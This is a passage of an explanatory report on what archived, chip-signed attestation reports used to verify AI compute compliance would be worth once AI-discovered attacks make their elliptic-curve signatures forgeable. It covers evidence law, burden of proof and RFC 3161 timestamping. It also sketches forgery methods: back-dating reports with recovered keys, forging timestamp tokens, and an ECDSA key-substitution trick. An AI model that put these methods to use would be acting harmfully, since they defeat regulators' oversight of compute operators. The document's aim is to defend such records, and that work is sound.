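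The time needed to recover each key matters to a forger who needs many keys. The operator in the earlier example needed 2,000 chip keys to rewrite March 2027. At ten minutes a key, one machine would finish in two weeks. At five days a key, it would need 27 years, and the operator would do better to attack the manufacturer's certificate key, even if that key is a long RSA key. These times are for 256-bit keys, and P-384 keys would take longer. If machines are slow, then for a period after the break date a forger could recover a few valuable keys but could not rewrite an archive chip by chip.

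No existing machine comes close to either design. In April 2026 a quantum computer was used to break a 15-bit elliptic-curve key, the largest broken that way up to then. A 15-bit key has only 32,768 possible values, and a laptop can try them all in a fraction of a second. The experiment is therefore little help in predicting when a 256-bit key will be broken. That depends on whether engineers can combine thousands of atoms, or hundreds of thousands of circuits, into a machine that corrects its own errors for hours or days. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, notes that predictions vary widely on when, or whether, such a machine will exist.

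Based on the quantum evidence alone, an operator might reasonably have planned for ECDSA and RSA to be broken some time in the 2030s. Many records with a ten-year retention period would still have to be kept at that point.

### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the day of the advisory described earlier, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed in a joint statement that American companies had found something that affects cryptography in current use. They judged that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The agencies did not name an algorithm and, as Hurst points out, they did not say how much security was lost or what resources an attack would require.

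Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a fuller statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were mathematical and had always existed. According to the statement, the findings leave NIST's post-quantum standards intact, are unrelated to Anthropic's work on lattices, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

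None of these statements names the weak algorithms. Valsorda infers from the wording of official documents that the 256-bit curves are in trouble, that RSA and P-384 may serve as stopgaps, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. He reasons that a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a much better quantum computer, which the agencies did not mention. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance never describes the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway.

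Reports from the following days support Valsorda. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, relays a *New York Times* report that AI models found a major weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, which an attacker could exploit without a quantum computer. The newspaper's sources said the weakness was limited to a "weaker version" of the method, which is consistent with a problem in the shorter curves. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collects several other accounts. In one, the security writer Bruce Schneier says a source he considers reliable told him that P-256 "was broken", and adds that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. They call an algorithm broken when someone finds an attack notably faster than the best one known, even if the attack is impractical.

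The evidence on RSA is more reassuring. Bellovin reads the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. The mathematician John D. Cook, whom Tsai quotes, had also heard that nothing had changed for RSA. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, was more cautious and told organisations to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. Prince may also have been thinking of quantum computers, since the advice was to move everything to post-quantum methods.

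### How large the weakness might be

Cook also reported a rumour that the newly discovered algorithm would break an elliptic curve with an N-bit key in about 2 to the power N/3 steps. The best published attack takes about 2 to the power N/2 steps.

| Curve | Steps with the published attack | Steps if the rumour is true |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 2¹²⁸ | about 2⁸⁵ |
| P-384 | 2¹⁹² | 2¹²⁸ |
| P-521 | about 2²⁶⁰ | about 2¹⁷⁴ |

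These numbers would explain the NSA's advice. P-384 would drop to the security level that engineers had until then accepted for P-256, which is still far too hard to break, while attacking P-256 would take about seven trillion times less work.

Even so, 2⁸⁵ steps is a great deal of work. A million chips, each carrying out a billion steps a second, would need about 1,500 years to recover one P-256 key. Purpose-built chips a thousand times faster would cut this to a year and a half. Nobody outside a few institutions knows what a step of the new algorithm involves, so the actual work could be much more or less. But the calculation shows how the official statements could all be accurate, since the attack could be within reach of a government or a very large company without posing a widespread threat. Valsorda suggests a similar reading of "immediate and widespread", in which the attack is barely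 practical and few organisations can afford it.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the most direct account of what the companies believe. At least three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the government they had made unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Marin Ivezic, also quoted by Tsai, heard from sources that the lab involved expects to need at least six months to demonstrate the attack, which puts the earliest demonstration around June 2027. Ivezic had not seen the work and could not tell how much of the delay came from mathematics, engineering, computing or decisions about disclosure.

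If June 2027 is right, a ten-year record signed with P-256 in December 2026 would be forgeable for nine and a half of its ten years. A log entry signed at the same time and kept for the six-month minimum would only just reach the end of its period before forgery became possible. June 2027 is the earliest date in a second-hand estimate, and the demonstration might come much later or use a smaller key. But on present evidence, an operator cannot safely plan around a later date.

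The work needed to forge an archive also depends on what the attack requires besides the public key. A post on the blog int08h, also in Tsai's collection, distinguishes three possibilities that would affect compliance records very differently.

An attack might need many signatures from the same device, which would protect a key that has signed only a few messages. Attestation keys would not have this protection, because each of the fictional operator's chips signs 8,760 reports a year and the archive keeps them all together.

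An attack might instead use a huge table that someone computes once for a whole curve. Recovering the first key would then take an enormous amount of computation, but every later key on that curve would take little. With a table for P-256, a forger could go from recovering one Intel processor's key to recovering thousands with little extra computation, so there would be no gradual period like the one slow quantum computers would allow.

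If an attack needs only the public key and has to start again for each key, a forger would have to repeat the whole attack for every chip. An operator that wanted to rewrite 2,000 chips' reports might give up, while a forger who needed only a single certificate authority's key might not.

An archive with several kinds of signature may keep some of its value after one kind becomes forgeable. If an Intel quote is signed with P-256, and a verifier checked it in 2026 and recorded the result in an RSA-signed token, an inspector could still rely on the token after the quote becomes forgeable. The token is evidence only of what the verifier recorded in it, and only until RSA signatures can be forged too. An operator that kept the quote but discarded the token would lose this evidence.

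### A break date that may stay secret

The break date can pass without anyone announcing it. Observers expected some warning with quantum computers, because a machine with half a million qubits is a large engineering project and its builders would probably demonstrate smaller versions first. An algorithm for ordinary computers might give no such warning, because a company or government that found one could run it in an existing data centre.

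In 2026, such knowledge stayed private for months, according to VandeHei, who traces the private conversations between the companies and the government back to the summer. According to *New York Times* sources cited by Tangermann, Anthropic had known of the elliptic-curve weakness since at least October, and OpenAI reproduced it in November. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same work or different discoveries, and outsiders cannot tell which because the exact dates have been withheld.

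Later discoveries may reach the public even more slowly. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Tangermann cites a Reuters report that the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI-assisted cryptography research, including security clearances for company staff. Such restrictions might delay the break by keeping the method from criminals and foreign governments, but they would also make it harder for an inspector to learn when the method first worked.

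Others may obtain the method even if it is kept secret. Schneier expects limits on one company's research to help for a few months, until openly available models catch up. Ivezic believes officials warned industry instead of keeping the capability to themselves because they expect others to find the same weakness soon. VandeHei mentions a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the work. A forger who obtained the method would have good reason to stay silent, because inspectors would stop relying on the signatures as soon as they heard of it.

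AI companies are among the organisations most likely to be able to recover these keys, because they have very large numbers of chips and some of them know the mathematics. Regulators may want to check the compliance records of these same companies. Anthropic and OpenAI report that they have restricted access to the findings and tightened the security of their strongest models, and nothing suggests that either has forged anything. Still, a regulator cannot assume that a company it inspects would be among the last to be able to recover the keys.

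An inspector is also unlikely to be able to tell from the break's effects when it happened. Bitcoin, for example, depends on a 256-bit curve, so a thief who could recover keys might be expected to empty old wallets first. Tsai quotes a report by Omkar Godbole that, hours after the NSA's warning, 50 bitcoins were moved to newer and safer addresses from each of four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year. The most likely explanation is that frightened owners moved them. But the public ledger shows only that someone produced valid signatures, and it would look the same if someone else had computed the keys.

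A party to a later dispute could therefore choose among several dates for P-256:

| Proposed date | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 2015 or earlier | A suspicion that the NSA already knew of a weakness |
| Summer 2026 | Reported private talks between the companies and the government |
| October 2026 | Reported date by which Anthropic knew |
| 2 December 2026 | The NSA's public warning |
| June 2027 or later | Second-hand estimate of the first demonstration |

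The earliest date comes from *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026). Wang suspects that the NSA had an expensive but workable attack on 256-bit curves by 2015, because its 2015 list of approved algorithms left out P-256 and every algorithm on the list is still acceptable as a stopgap in 2026. The argument is suggestive but weak, because an agency that only wanted a wider safety margin would also have chosen longer keys, and those keys would also have survived a later discovery. Bellovin's more ordinary explanation for the NSA's caution is that the agency had begun to worry about quantum computers and did not want its partners to spend heavily on elliptic curves.

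Wang's theory can cause trouble even if it is wrong. Most of the dates in the table mark when someone knew of a weakness, which may be long before anyone recovered a key, and a party to a dispute can conflate the two. Suppose an outside body received the hash of an Intel quote on 15 March 2027, and the quote shows forbidden software. In 2035 the operator argues that the break came in October 2026, so someone could have forged the quote before its hash was lodged. The regulator replies that nobody demonstrated an attack until mid-2027. If the quote had shown approved software, each side might well have argued the opposite.

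When a key's break date is disputed, a record preserved before the earliest credible break date is safe from this objection, while the preservation date doesn't help a record preserved after the public demonstration. For records preserved in between, the outcome depends on which break date the parties or a court accept. Each month without outside evidence puts more P-256 and Ed25519 records into that disputed interval. The interval has probably not begun for P-384 and RSA records, so an operator that lodges their hashes now can still place them before any break date the public evidence supports.

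## What would an old signature still be worth to a court or regulator?

Suppose the fictional operator's dispute with its regulator reaches a court in September 2035, fifteen months after the illustrative break date. Both sides have reports dated March 2027 with valid signatures, but a forger could have made any of those signatures last week. The reports can still serve as evidence, because a court decides separately whether to admit a record, how much weight to give it, and which side has to prove that it is genuine. A broken algorithm hardly affects admission, but it can remove most of a record's weight, and the outcome may then depend on who has the burden of proof.

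### Whether a court would admit the record

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar for authenticating evidence in US federal courts. The party offering an item needs only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims. The judge does not have to be convinced, as long as a reasonable jury could be. The rule's examples of adequate proof include testimony from someone who knows the item and evidence that describes a system and shows it produces accurate results. None of the examples mentions a digital signature. A court that would have admitted an unsigned log in 2027 can therefore admit a log in 2035 whose signature has become worthless.

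Two further rules, in force since December 2017, let a party replace a live witness with a written certificate. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies that the copy matches, usually by comparing hashes. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of a Windows computer that automatically logs every USB drive plugged into it. A technician can certify how the log works instead of travelling to court, and the operator's engineers could do the same for chip reports.

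Neither certificate establishes when a report was signed. An engineer can truthfully certify in 2035 that the court's copy has the same hash as the file in the archive, but this would also be true if the archived file were forged. An engineer can also certify that the chips produce accurate reports, but the court would still not know whether a chip produced this one.

The other side can object, but according to *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time*, a speculative possibility of tampering is not enough. The article contrasts this with the case of an injured woman whose opponent has a photograph of her dancing a few weeks after the injury. The photograph came from her ex-husband's phone, and she says he edited her into it. For a chip report, comparable grounds might be that it came from a business rival, or that storage logs show someone rewriting the archive in 2035.

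The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) cites *United States v. Peterson*, a 2019 appeal involving a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages. The appeal court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the demonstration because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. A judge might exclude general testimony about broken elliptic curves for the same reason. After the break date, however, an expert could recover chip 4471's key and use it to sign a new report dated 14 March 2027. That demonstration would be much harder to exclude, although it would still prove only that a forgery was possible.

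Scholars disagree about how much Rule 901 requires. On the usual view, a party must offer evidence of the facts that make the item relevant, including, here, that the chip signed the report in 2027. Johnson (2025) argues that the party must offer evidence only for what it claims about the item. On that reading, a regulator could offer a report only as a file from the operator's archive and authenticate it through the inspector who copied it, and the parties could still dispute its date.

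Hearsay rules make some logs easier to use against the operator than in its favour. A log entry typed by an employee is usually hearsay if the operator offers it to prove that the entry is true, whereas a chip's report is not, because a machine is not a person making a statement. For the employee's entry, the operator would normally rely on the business records exception, which requires that someone made the record "at or near the time" of the event. After the break date, the signature no longer helps to show that the entry was made then. A regulator using the entry against the operator doesn't need the exception, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when an opponent offers them.

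The Federal Rules of Evidence apply to a list of courts that does not include regulatory agencies. A regulator reviewing an archive may therefore decide how much weight to give the records without first ruling on whether they are admissible.

### How much weight remains

A simple calculation shows how forgery reduces weight. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that the operator complied and that it did not. The operator then produces a full set of validly signed reports showing approved firmware. An operator that complied would certainly have such a set. If q is the chance that a violator would have one too, the probability that this operator complied is

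1 ÷ (1 + q)

Before the break date, a violator would have had to steal the keys from inside the chips to forge the reports, so q might be one in a thousand, and the regulator could be 99.9% confident of compliance. If half of all violators could and would forge the reports after that date, that confidence drops to 67%. If all of them could and would, it drops to 50%, and the regulator has learned nothing from the reports.

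q would probably rise gradually. While recovering a key is slow or expensive, few violators could forge reports from 2,000 chips, so a complete month of reports would still carry some weight after a single report no longer did. An operator has no motive to forge proof of its own violation, so incriminating reports on its own servers remain strong evidence unless an intruder could have put them there.

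### Who has to prove what

Unresolved doubt hurts whichever side has the burden of proof. In an enforcement case that is normally the regulator, who has to prove the violation, but some rules instead require the operator to demonstrate compliance.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a rule on deepfakes that suggests how courts might divide the burden of proving authenticity. A party alleging fabrication would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. Testimony from a witness who knows the item would ordinarily not be enough to meet that standard, because the witness might sincerely mistake a fake for the original. An engineer who recognises the format of a chip report could make the same mistake.

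The draft applies only to fabrication with generative AI, so it would not cover a report that someone copied, edited and signed with a recovered key. In May 2026 the Committee decided that courts did not yet need the rule. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen had reported dealing with deepfakes.

European law relies more on presumptions. Under eIDAS, the European Union's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a court may not reject an electronic document merely because it is electronic. The regulation gives stronger effects to "qualified" services, whose providers are under the supervision of national authorities. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. For other qualified services, the court starts from a presumption that the opponent has to rebut:

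| Qualified service | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| Seal (an organisation's equivalent of a signature) | The data are intact and their stated origin is correct |
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate and the data are intact |
| Archive | The data are intact and their origin is correct, for as long as the provider preserves them |
| Ledger | The records are intact and in their true chronological order |

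Attestation reports get none of these presumptions on their own, because a qualified certificate identifies a person or an organisation and a chip's certificate identifies only the chip. To gain the presumptions, the operator would have to apply a qualified seal to the reports or place them with a qualified service.

Even a qualified signature does not prove when it was made. Under Article 32 of eIDAS, it is valid only if the certificate was valid "at the time of signing", and a forger can choose a date when the certificate was valid. In *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme*, Mets and Parsovs (2019) argue that many lawyers and technologists wrongly believe Estonia's national scheme reliably proves when someone signed a document. They find that the scheme meets neither the legal requirement to establish the time of signing nor the requirement to confirm that the certificate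 was valid then.

EU law provides for signature algorithms weakening over time. eIDAS requires qualified preservation services to be able to keep signatures trustworthy "beyond the technological validity period". Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/1946* (2025) reproduces the reasons for the detailed rules on these services, which include proving that a signature existed and keeping that proof accessible. For qualified archives, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2532* (2025) requires providers to monitor the strength of the algorithms they have used and to act if one is likely to become unsuitable. An operator that pays for such a service gets the presumption, and the provider must maintain the evidence behind it.

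The eIDAS presumption for timestamps has no expiry date. Read literally, it would still apply after forgers could recover the timestamping authority's key. An opponent would then have to persuade the court that the timestamp might be forged, and the regulation sets no standard for how much evidence that takes.

### Showing when someone signed

Barker's 2009 guidance for NIST, SP 800-102, warns about dates written in messages and also explains what various kinds of outside evidence establish about when a message was signed. For most of these kinds of evidence, a timestamping authority signs a statement of the time, often together with data from the requester.

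| Step taken | What it establishes | Excludes signing after the break date? |
|---|---|---|
| The signer includes a timestamp in the message, then signs | The signature is later than the timestamp | No |
| The signer includes the recipient's nonce, then signs | The signature is later than the nonce | No |
| The signer timestamps a hash of the unsigned message, then signs | The text is older than the timestamp, but the signature is later | No |
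| Someone timestamps the signature | The signature is older than the timestamp | Yes, if the timestamp predates the break |
| The signer includes one timestamp, and someone timestamps the signature | The signature falls between the two times | Yes, if the second timestamp predates the break |

The third row could mislead an inspector. In 2027 a dishonest operator could write a false report and timestamp the report's hash, even though it couldn't yet sign the report. In 2035 it could recover the chip's key and add the signature. The timestamp would be genuine and would match the text, but the chip would never have signed the report. To prevent this, operators have to timestamp the signature or the complete signed record.

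The recipient can also request the timestamp in the fourth row without the signer's help, so a regulator can secure the dates of the reports it receives. According to Barker, any third party that also trusts the timestamping authority can rely on the resulting evidence.

NIST withdrew SP 800-102 on 1 July 2025, as it had proposed (NIST, 2025). It prefers two newer standards, ANSI X9.95 and ISO/IEC 18014. The withdrawal does not affect the reasoning in the table.

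### No ruling so far

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the value of a signature whose algorithm was later broken. In a somewhat similar case, the Tallinn Circuit Court (2019) considered whether an MD5 hash was enough to prove that nobody had altered digital evidence. MD5 is an old hash function for which researchers can easily produce two files with the same hash. The case did not concern when the evidence had been signed.

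Regulators faced a similar problem in 2017, when researchers found that some widely used security chips generated RSA keys in a way that made it feasible to compute the private key from the public one. Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* quotes a letter to Estonia saying that Austria had revoked all the certificates a qualified provider had issued before 9 June 2017. This stopped people from relying on new signatures made with those keys. But under eIDAS, a revoked certificate loses its validity only from the moment of revocation, so a signature with an earlier date still passes that test, even if a forger back-dated it.

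### Hansen's objection

Without a ruling, people can only argue about what a court would probably do. In April 2026, Hansen replied on the GnuPG mailing list to the example of a contract back-dated by 25 years, and imagined the defence lawyer's response. The lawyer would point out that nothing in the historical record suggests anyone made this contract, and ask for forensic experts to search the plaintiff's computers and accounts. The lawyer would then repudiate the signature, because anyone can now forge signatures made with the old algorithm, and allege fraud on the court. Hansen expects this to work because lawyers repudiate forged documents all the time.

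This is persuasive for contracts. A real contract usually leaves payments, letters and people who remember it, and a forger cannot easily add matching records to other people's files. But Hansen's final step implies that the signature has lost its value, because a dishonest signer could repudiate a genuine contract on the same ground. The other party could once have relied on the signature to show who had agreed. Now they also need the payments and letters, which might have been enough without the signature.

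Hansen's other two steps work less well for machine reports. Chip 4471's report was one of 240,000 that the operator's chips signed on 14 March 2027. Nobody paid for it, replied to it or remembers it. Even a genuine report would have left few traces elsewhere, so their absence is weak evidence of forgery. A forensic search may find more, but the operator controls most of the computers involved and has had eight years to prepare them. The consultancy Ankura's *Quantum Computing Meets Digital Evidence* warns that a forger could also rewrite and re-sign chain-of-custody logs, which record who handled a piece of evidence and when. Investigators might then use forged logs to check a forged report.

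Thiel and Thiel argue in *Quantum Computer Resistant Cryptographic Methods and Their Suitability for Long-Term Preservation* that a signature generally needs to be secure only until someone verifies it, and that today's certificates will probably have expired before a quantum computer can break them. This is reasonable for a message that the recipient checks on arrival, but an inspector may check an archived report for the first time in 2035. Expiry does not prevent forgery either, because the forger can date the report to a time when the certificate was valid. Thiel and Thiel do advise caution where signing keys have very long validity periods, and AMD's certificates last from seven to 25 years.

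### What else the operator would hold

The reply to Hansen holds only if operators do not usually have plenty of other evidence. They have some, but much of it does not show which firmware a chip ran.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could show about March 2027 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate log | The operator | Little, because the operator can rewrite both copies | Whether either copy is original |
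| Off-site backup | An outside company | What the archive contained on the day of the backup | Whether the operator's typed entries were true |
| Request records | The verification service | That someone had a chip's report checked, and perhaps the result | Hours when nobody requested a check |
| Invoices | The operator and its customers | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | The firmware |
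| Electricity bills | The operator and the power company | Roughly how heavily the site was in use | The firmware and the customer's software |
| The chips | The operator, if it still has them | That a chip exists and holds the key in its certificate | The firmware it ran eight years earlier |

Invoices and electricity bills are more useful for checking some rules than others. If a rule limits how much computing a customer may use, they can confirm or contradict the logs, and a forger cannot easily change the copies held by customers and the power company. If the rule concerns firmware, these documents would look the same whether or not the operator complied.

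The chips are of limited help. An inspector who has chip 4471 can have it sign a new nonce and compare its public key with the one in the archive. This would expose a false certificate, but not a report forged with the chip's own recovered private key. The chip may also be gone, because with the six-year service life assumed earlier, the operator would have retired it in early 2033, about two and a half years before the trial.

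### Four disputes about March 2027

Each dispute below is about whether 2,000 of the operator's chips ran forbidden firmware in March 2027. In each one, nobody gave an outside party a hash of the reports before the break date.

| Dispute | What the chips ran | Who offers reports in 2035 | The reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent operator | Approved firmware | The operator | Genuine, showing compliance |
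| Forging violator | Forbidden firmware | The operator | Forged, showing compliance |
| False accuser | Approved firmware | A business rival | Forged, showing a violation |
| Denying violator | Forbidden firmware | A former employee | Genuine, showing a violation |

In the first two disputes, an operator presents validly signed reports that clear it. In the last two, an outsider presents validly signed reports of a violation, and the operator calls them fakes. The court cannot use the signatures to tell the true case from the false one in either pair.

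The innocent operator has lost what would have been a nearly complete defence. It still wins if the regulator has to prove the violation and has only a suspicion, but if the operator has to demonstrate compliance, it needs outside evidence about firmware. A customer may have checked the chips' reports at the time and kept the results, or the verification service may still have its records. Either would settle the matter for the chips and hours it covers, which may be only a small part of the 1.5 million reports in dispute.

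The violator's forged reports look just like the innocent operator's. The regulator probably cannot keep them out of court by arguing that forgery was possible, so it has to find evidence that contradicts them, such as an outside backup from 2028, an engineer's emails about the forbidden firmware, or signs that someone rewrote 1.5 million files in 2035. One genuine backup could expose the whole set. Such evidence decides the case if it survives, but the violator knows what to destroy and has had years to do it. The violator wins if the regulator has the burden of proof and finds nothing.

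Hansen's argument works best against a rival who makes a false accusation. The rival has to explain where the reports came from and where they have been for eight years, and the operator can ask to have the rival's computers searched. Each chip signed one report an hour, so the operator can also produce its own report for every disputed hour. The rival would then have to argue that the operator had replaced them all. Backups and verification records will usually settle this in the operator's favour, and without them the accusation should fail for lack of proof. The risk is greater if the forger sends the reports to the regulator anonymously, because nobody can then search the forger's computers and the regulator may open a long investigation.

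An operator that broke the rules and denies it can use every argument available to an innocent operator who is falsely accused. American judges have some power to limit such denials. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules discusses the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when juries know about deepfakes and start to doubt everything. It cites a case in which a New York federal court overturned a judgment for the defendant because the defence lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without any basis. An operator in 2035 would have a better basis, since it could show that the chip's key was recoverable.

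The outcome of this last dispute depends mainly on where the reports were found. If inspectors copied them from the operator's own servers, the operator would have to claim that an intruder had planted them, and few courts would believe that without signs of a break-in. If the former employee has the only copy, the operator's denial may well succeed unless emails, backups or other staff support the employee's account.

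A violator with access to the keys would probably do more than deny the reports, for example by replacing the incriminating files on its servers with forged ones and then challenging the employee's copies. The court would then have to compare how each side had stored its version of the files. The violator could present a professional archive with access logs and written procedures, while the employee might have only a drive kept at home since 2027.

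## How does a trusted timestamp protect an old signature?

The former employee in the last dispute would have a much stronger case with a timestamp token from March 2027. A timestamp token is a statement by a timestamping authority that a given hash existed at a given time. The authority never sees the reports and knows nothing about the chips, but its token can be used to rebut the claim that someone forged the reports after the break date.

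### The argument and its premises

Suppose chip 4471 signed a report on 14 March 2027 and an authority issued a token for it the next day. With the illustrative break date of 1 June 2034, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before 1 June 2034, only chip 4471 could sign with its key.
2. The signed report existed on 15 March 2027.
3. 15 March 2027 is before 1 June 2034.
4. Therefore, chip 4471 signed the report.

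Dilly and Martina, in *A Post-Quantum Evidence Layer for Incremental Migration of Legacy Digital Signature Systems*, base a preservation system on the same order of events. They stress that preservation does not make the old signature stronger. In 2035 a forger can still produce a report that passes the signature check, but cannot show that it existed in 2027.

If a thief physically extracted chip 4471's key in January 2027, premise 1 is false. The thief can sign false reports, and the authority will timestamp them like any others. The timestamp still limits the damage, because the thief cannot make a new report look older than the theft. Maniatis and colleagues recommend replacing signing keys regularly so that a stolen key is useful only briefly, but an operator cannot do this with a chip whose key is fixed for life. But stealing many keys would be expensive. If extraction cost $20,000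 a chip, which is within Garrett's estimate for TPMs, the operator would have to spend $40 million on 2,000 keys, and do so in 2027, before it knew of any inspection.

Premise 2 depends on the authority's honesty, because the authority could put a false time in a token. Its honesty in March 2027 matters less than its honesty later. Nobody can compute the hash of a forged report before the report exists, so a forger who signs in 2035 needs someone to issue a back-dated token in 2035. An authority that destroys its private key after retiring it can no longer issue one, even if someone bribes its staff. But an operator that runs its own authority could keep the key, so its tokens would be little use as evidence in its favour.

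An unknown break date puts premise 3 in doubt. Dilly and Martina tell inspectors to check that preservation happened before the algorithm was "considered practically compromised". A token from March 2027 probably passes this test for P-384 and RSA, but it falls within the disputed period for P-256. A party arguing for a later break date could cite Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, which reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Dilly and Martina's test also depends on who the attacker is, so a regulator might concede that a leading AI company could recover P-256 keys in March 2027 and still argue that this operator could not.

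### An RFC 3161 timestamp step by step

Most timestamping authorities use a protocol that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *RFC 3161*, specify. For chip 4471's report, it works like this:

1. The operator puts the report, its signature and the validation material in one file and hashes the file.
2. The operator sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and usually a nonce.
3. The authority checks that the hash has the right length, reads its clock and signs a token. The token contains the hash, the time, a unique serial number, the nonce and a reference to the authority's rules.
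4. The operator checks the token immediately and stores it with the file. The hash and nonce must match the request, the signature must be valid, and nobody should have revoked the authority's certificate.
5. In 2035 an inspector hashes the file again, compares the result with the token and checks the authority's signature. The inspector then reads the time in the token and checks that the chip's certificate was valid at that time.

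The authority is not allowed to examine the hash beyond checking its length, and the token does not identify the requester. The token is therefore not evidence that the report is true, or even that the file contains a report.

The certificate check in step 5 can fail for AMD reports, because an AMD certificate becomes valid only when someone requests it. If the operator requests the certificate years after the timestamp, a strict inspector will reject the signature. The operator should therefore request the certificate before the timestamp.

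The authority can also invalidate old tokens through a clerical mistake. When it retires a key, it revokes the key's certificate and can give a reason, such as that a newer key has replaced it. If it gives such a reason, tokens from before the revocation remain valid. If it gives none, Adams and colleagues require inspectors to treat every token signed with that key as invalid. The operator should keep evidence of why the authority stopped using the key.

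### What the hash has to cover

A timestamp protects only what the operator included in the hash. After the break date, someone can exploit anything that the operator left out.

| Left out of the hash | What someone could do after the break date |
|---|---|
| The chip's signature | Add a forged signature to a text that the operator wrote in 2027 |
| The certificates | Attach the old signature to a different report |
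| The revocation data | Forge an old revocation list to disown a genuine report |
| The result of the original check | Dispute which checks the report passed in 2027, and under which rules |

The second row may seem impossible, since a signature is supposed to fit only one message. But that is true only for a given public key. Adams and colleagues describe a common format in which the token covers just the hash of the signature. Suppose the operator used this format for an ECDSA signature (r, s). In 2035 a forger writes a different report with hash h′, finds a point R on the curve whose horizontal coordinate is r, and computes a new public key:

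Q′ = [s × r⁻¹]R − [h′ × r⁻¹]G

Putting Q′ into the ECDSA verification formula gives the point R, so the old signature is valid for the new report under the new key. The forger then uses the manufacturer's recovered certificate key to certify Q′ as chip 4471's key. The false report now has a genuine token from 2027, and the forger never needed the chip's private key. If the token had also covered the chip's certificate, the forger could not have replaced the public key.

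Even a timestamp on the full certificate chain does not prove that the root key belonged to the manufacturer. A root certificate is signed with its own key, so anyone can make one and put a manufacturer's name on it. In 2027 a dishonest operator could create a false root, use it to certify false chips, sign false reports and timestamp everything, all without breaking any algorithm. The inspector can detect this only by knowing which root key the manufacturer used in 2027. Maniatis and colleagues noticed the same problem with signed documents and proposed that a network of timestamping services keep dated copies of public keys. In their simulations, a network of 148 computers could agree on a new set of copies every couple of days.

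Dilly and Martina recommend that the archive check each signature when it arrives and include the result and the rules it applied in the hash. A full check took about a tenth of a second for the RSA-signed files they tested on a six-core computer. At that speed, checking the fictional operator's 240,000 daily reports one after another would take nearly seven hours. The effort is worthwhile because if the archive accepts a report that someone has already forged, the timestamp preserves the forgery.

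### The weakness of ordinary tokens

A timestamp token is also signed, and its signature usually relies on the same mathematics as the chip's. For example, Entrust's *Timestamping Authority overview* lists two forms of RSA for signing tokens. According to Identigate's *Post-Quantum eIDAS Signatures* (2026), most signatures under the EU's rules for trust services still use RSA or ECDSA.

To back-date a token in 2035, a forger computes the authority's private key from the public key in its certificate. The forger then hashes a newly forged report, writes "15 March 2027" in the time field, invents a serial number and signs the token with the recovered key. The token passes every check in step 5. One recovered authority key is enough to make any number of false tokens, whereas rewriting the March 2027 records also required recovering 2,000 chip keys.

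An ordinary timestamp token can still be valuable, because a forger needs both the chip's key and the timestamp authority's key. If the operator obtained the token in time, the report is safe until a forger can recover both keys. The dates below are illustrative.

| Chip's key recoverable from | Authority's key recoverable from | Forger can make a complete back-dated report from |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 (P-256) | June 2027 (P-256) | June 2027 |
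| June 2027 (P-256) | June 2034 (RSA) | June 2034 |
| June 2034 (P-384) | June 2027 (P-256) | June 2034 |
| June 2027 (P-256) | Not recoverable (post-quantum) | Not possible while the post-quantum signature holds |

An RSA token could therefore add seven years of protection to an Intel quote signed with P-256. A P-256 token adds nothing to an AMD report signed with P-384, because the chip's signature would outlast the token.

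Adams and colleagues say that if an authority's private key leaks, nobody can trust the tokens signed with it any longer, but a log of all the tokens the authority has issued may help to identify false ones. If a forger invents serial number 88,204, for example, an auditor might find in the log that the authority gave this number to a different hash. This works only if the forger can't alter the log, and the authority may have closed by 2035. They also suggest obtaining tokens from two authorities, which helps most when the two sign with different algorithms. If both use 2,048-bit RSA, the forger only has to repeat the same attack on the second key.

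### Post-quantum signatures on tokens

The most direct remedy is for the timestamping authority to sign with a post-quantum algorithm. Ascertia's *Implementing PKI & Digital Signatures using PQC in ADSS Server* lists RFC 3161, the timestamp protocol, among the standards that can use post-quantum algorithms without structural changes.

The authority's certificate also has to be signed with a post-quantum algorithm. Suppose the authority signs tokens with ML-DSA but its certificate is signed with RSA. A forger who recovers the RSA key can create a new ML-DSA key pair, certify it in the authority's name with a start date in 2027, and issue back-dated tokens with it, all without breaking the authority's real ML-DSA key.

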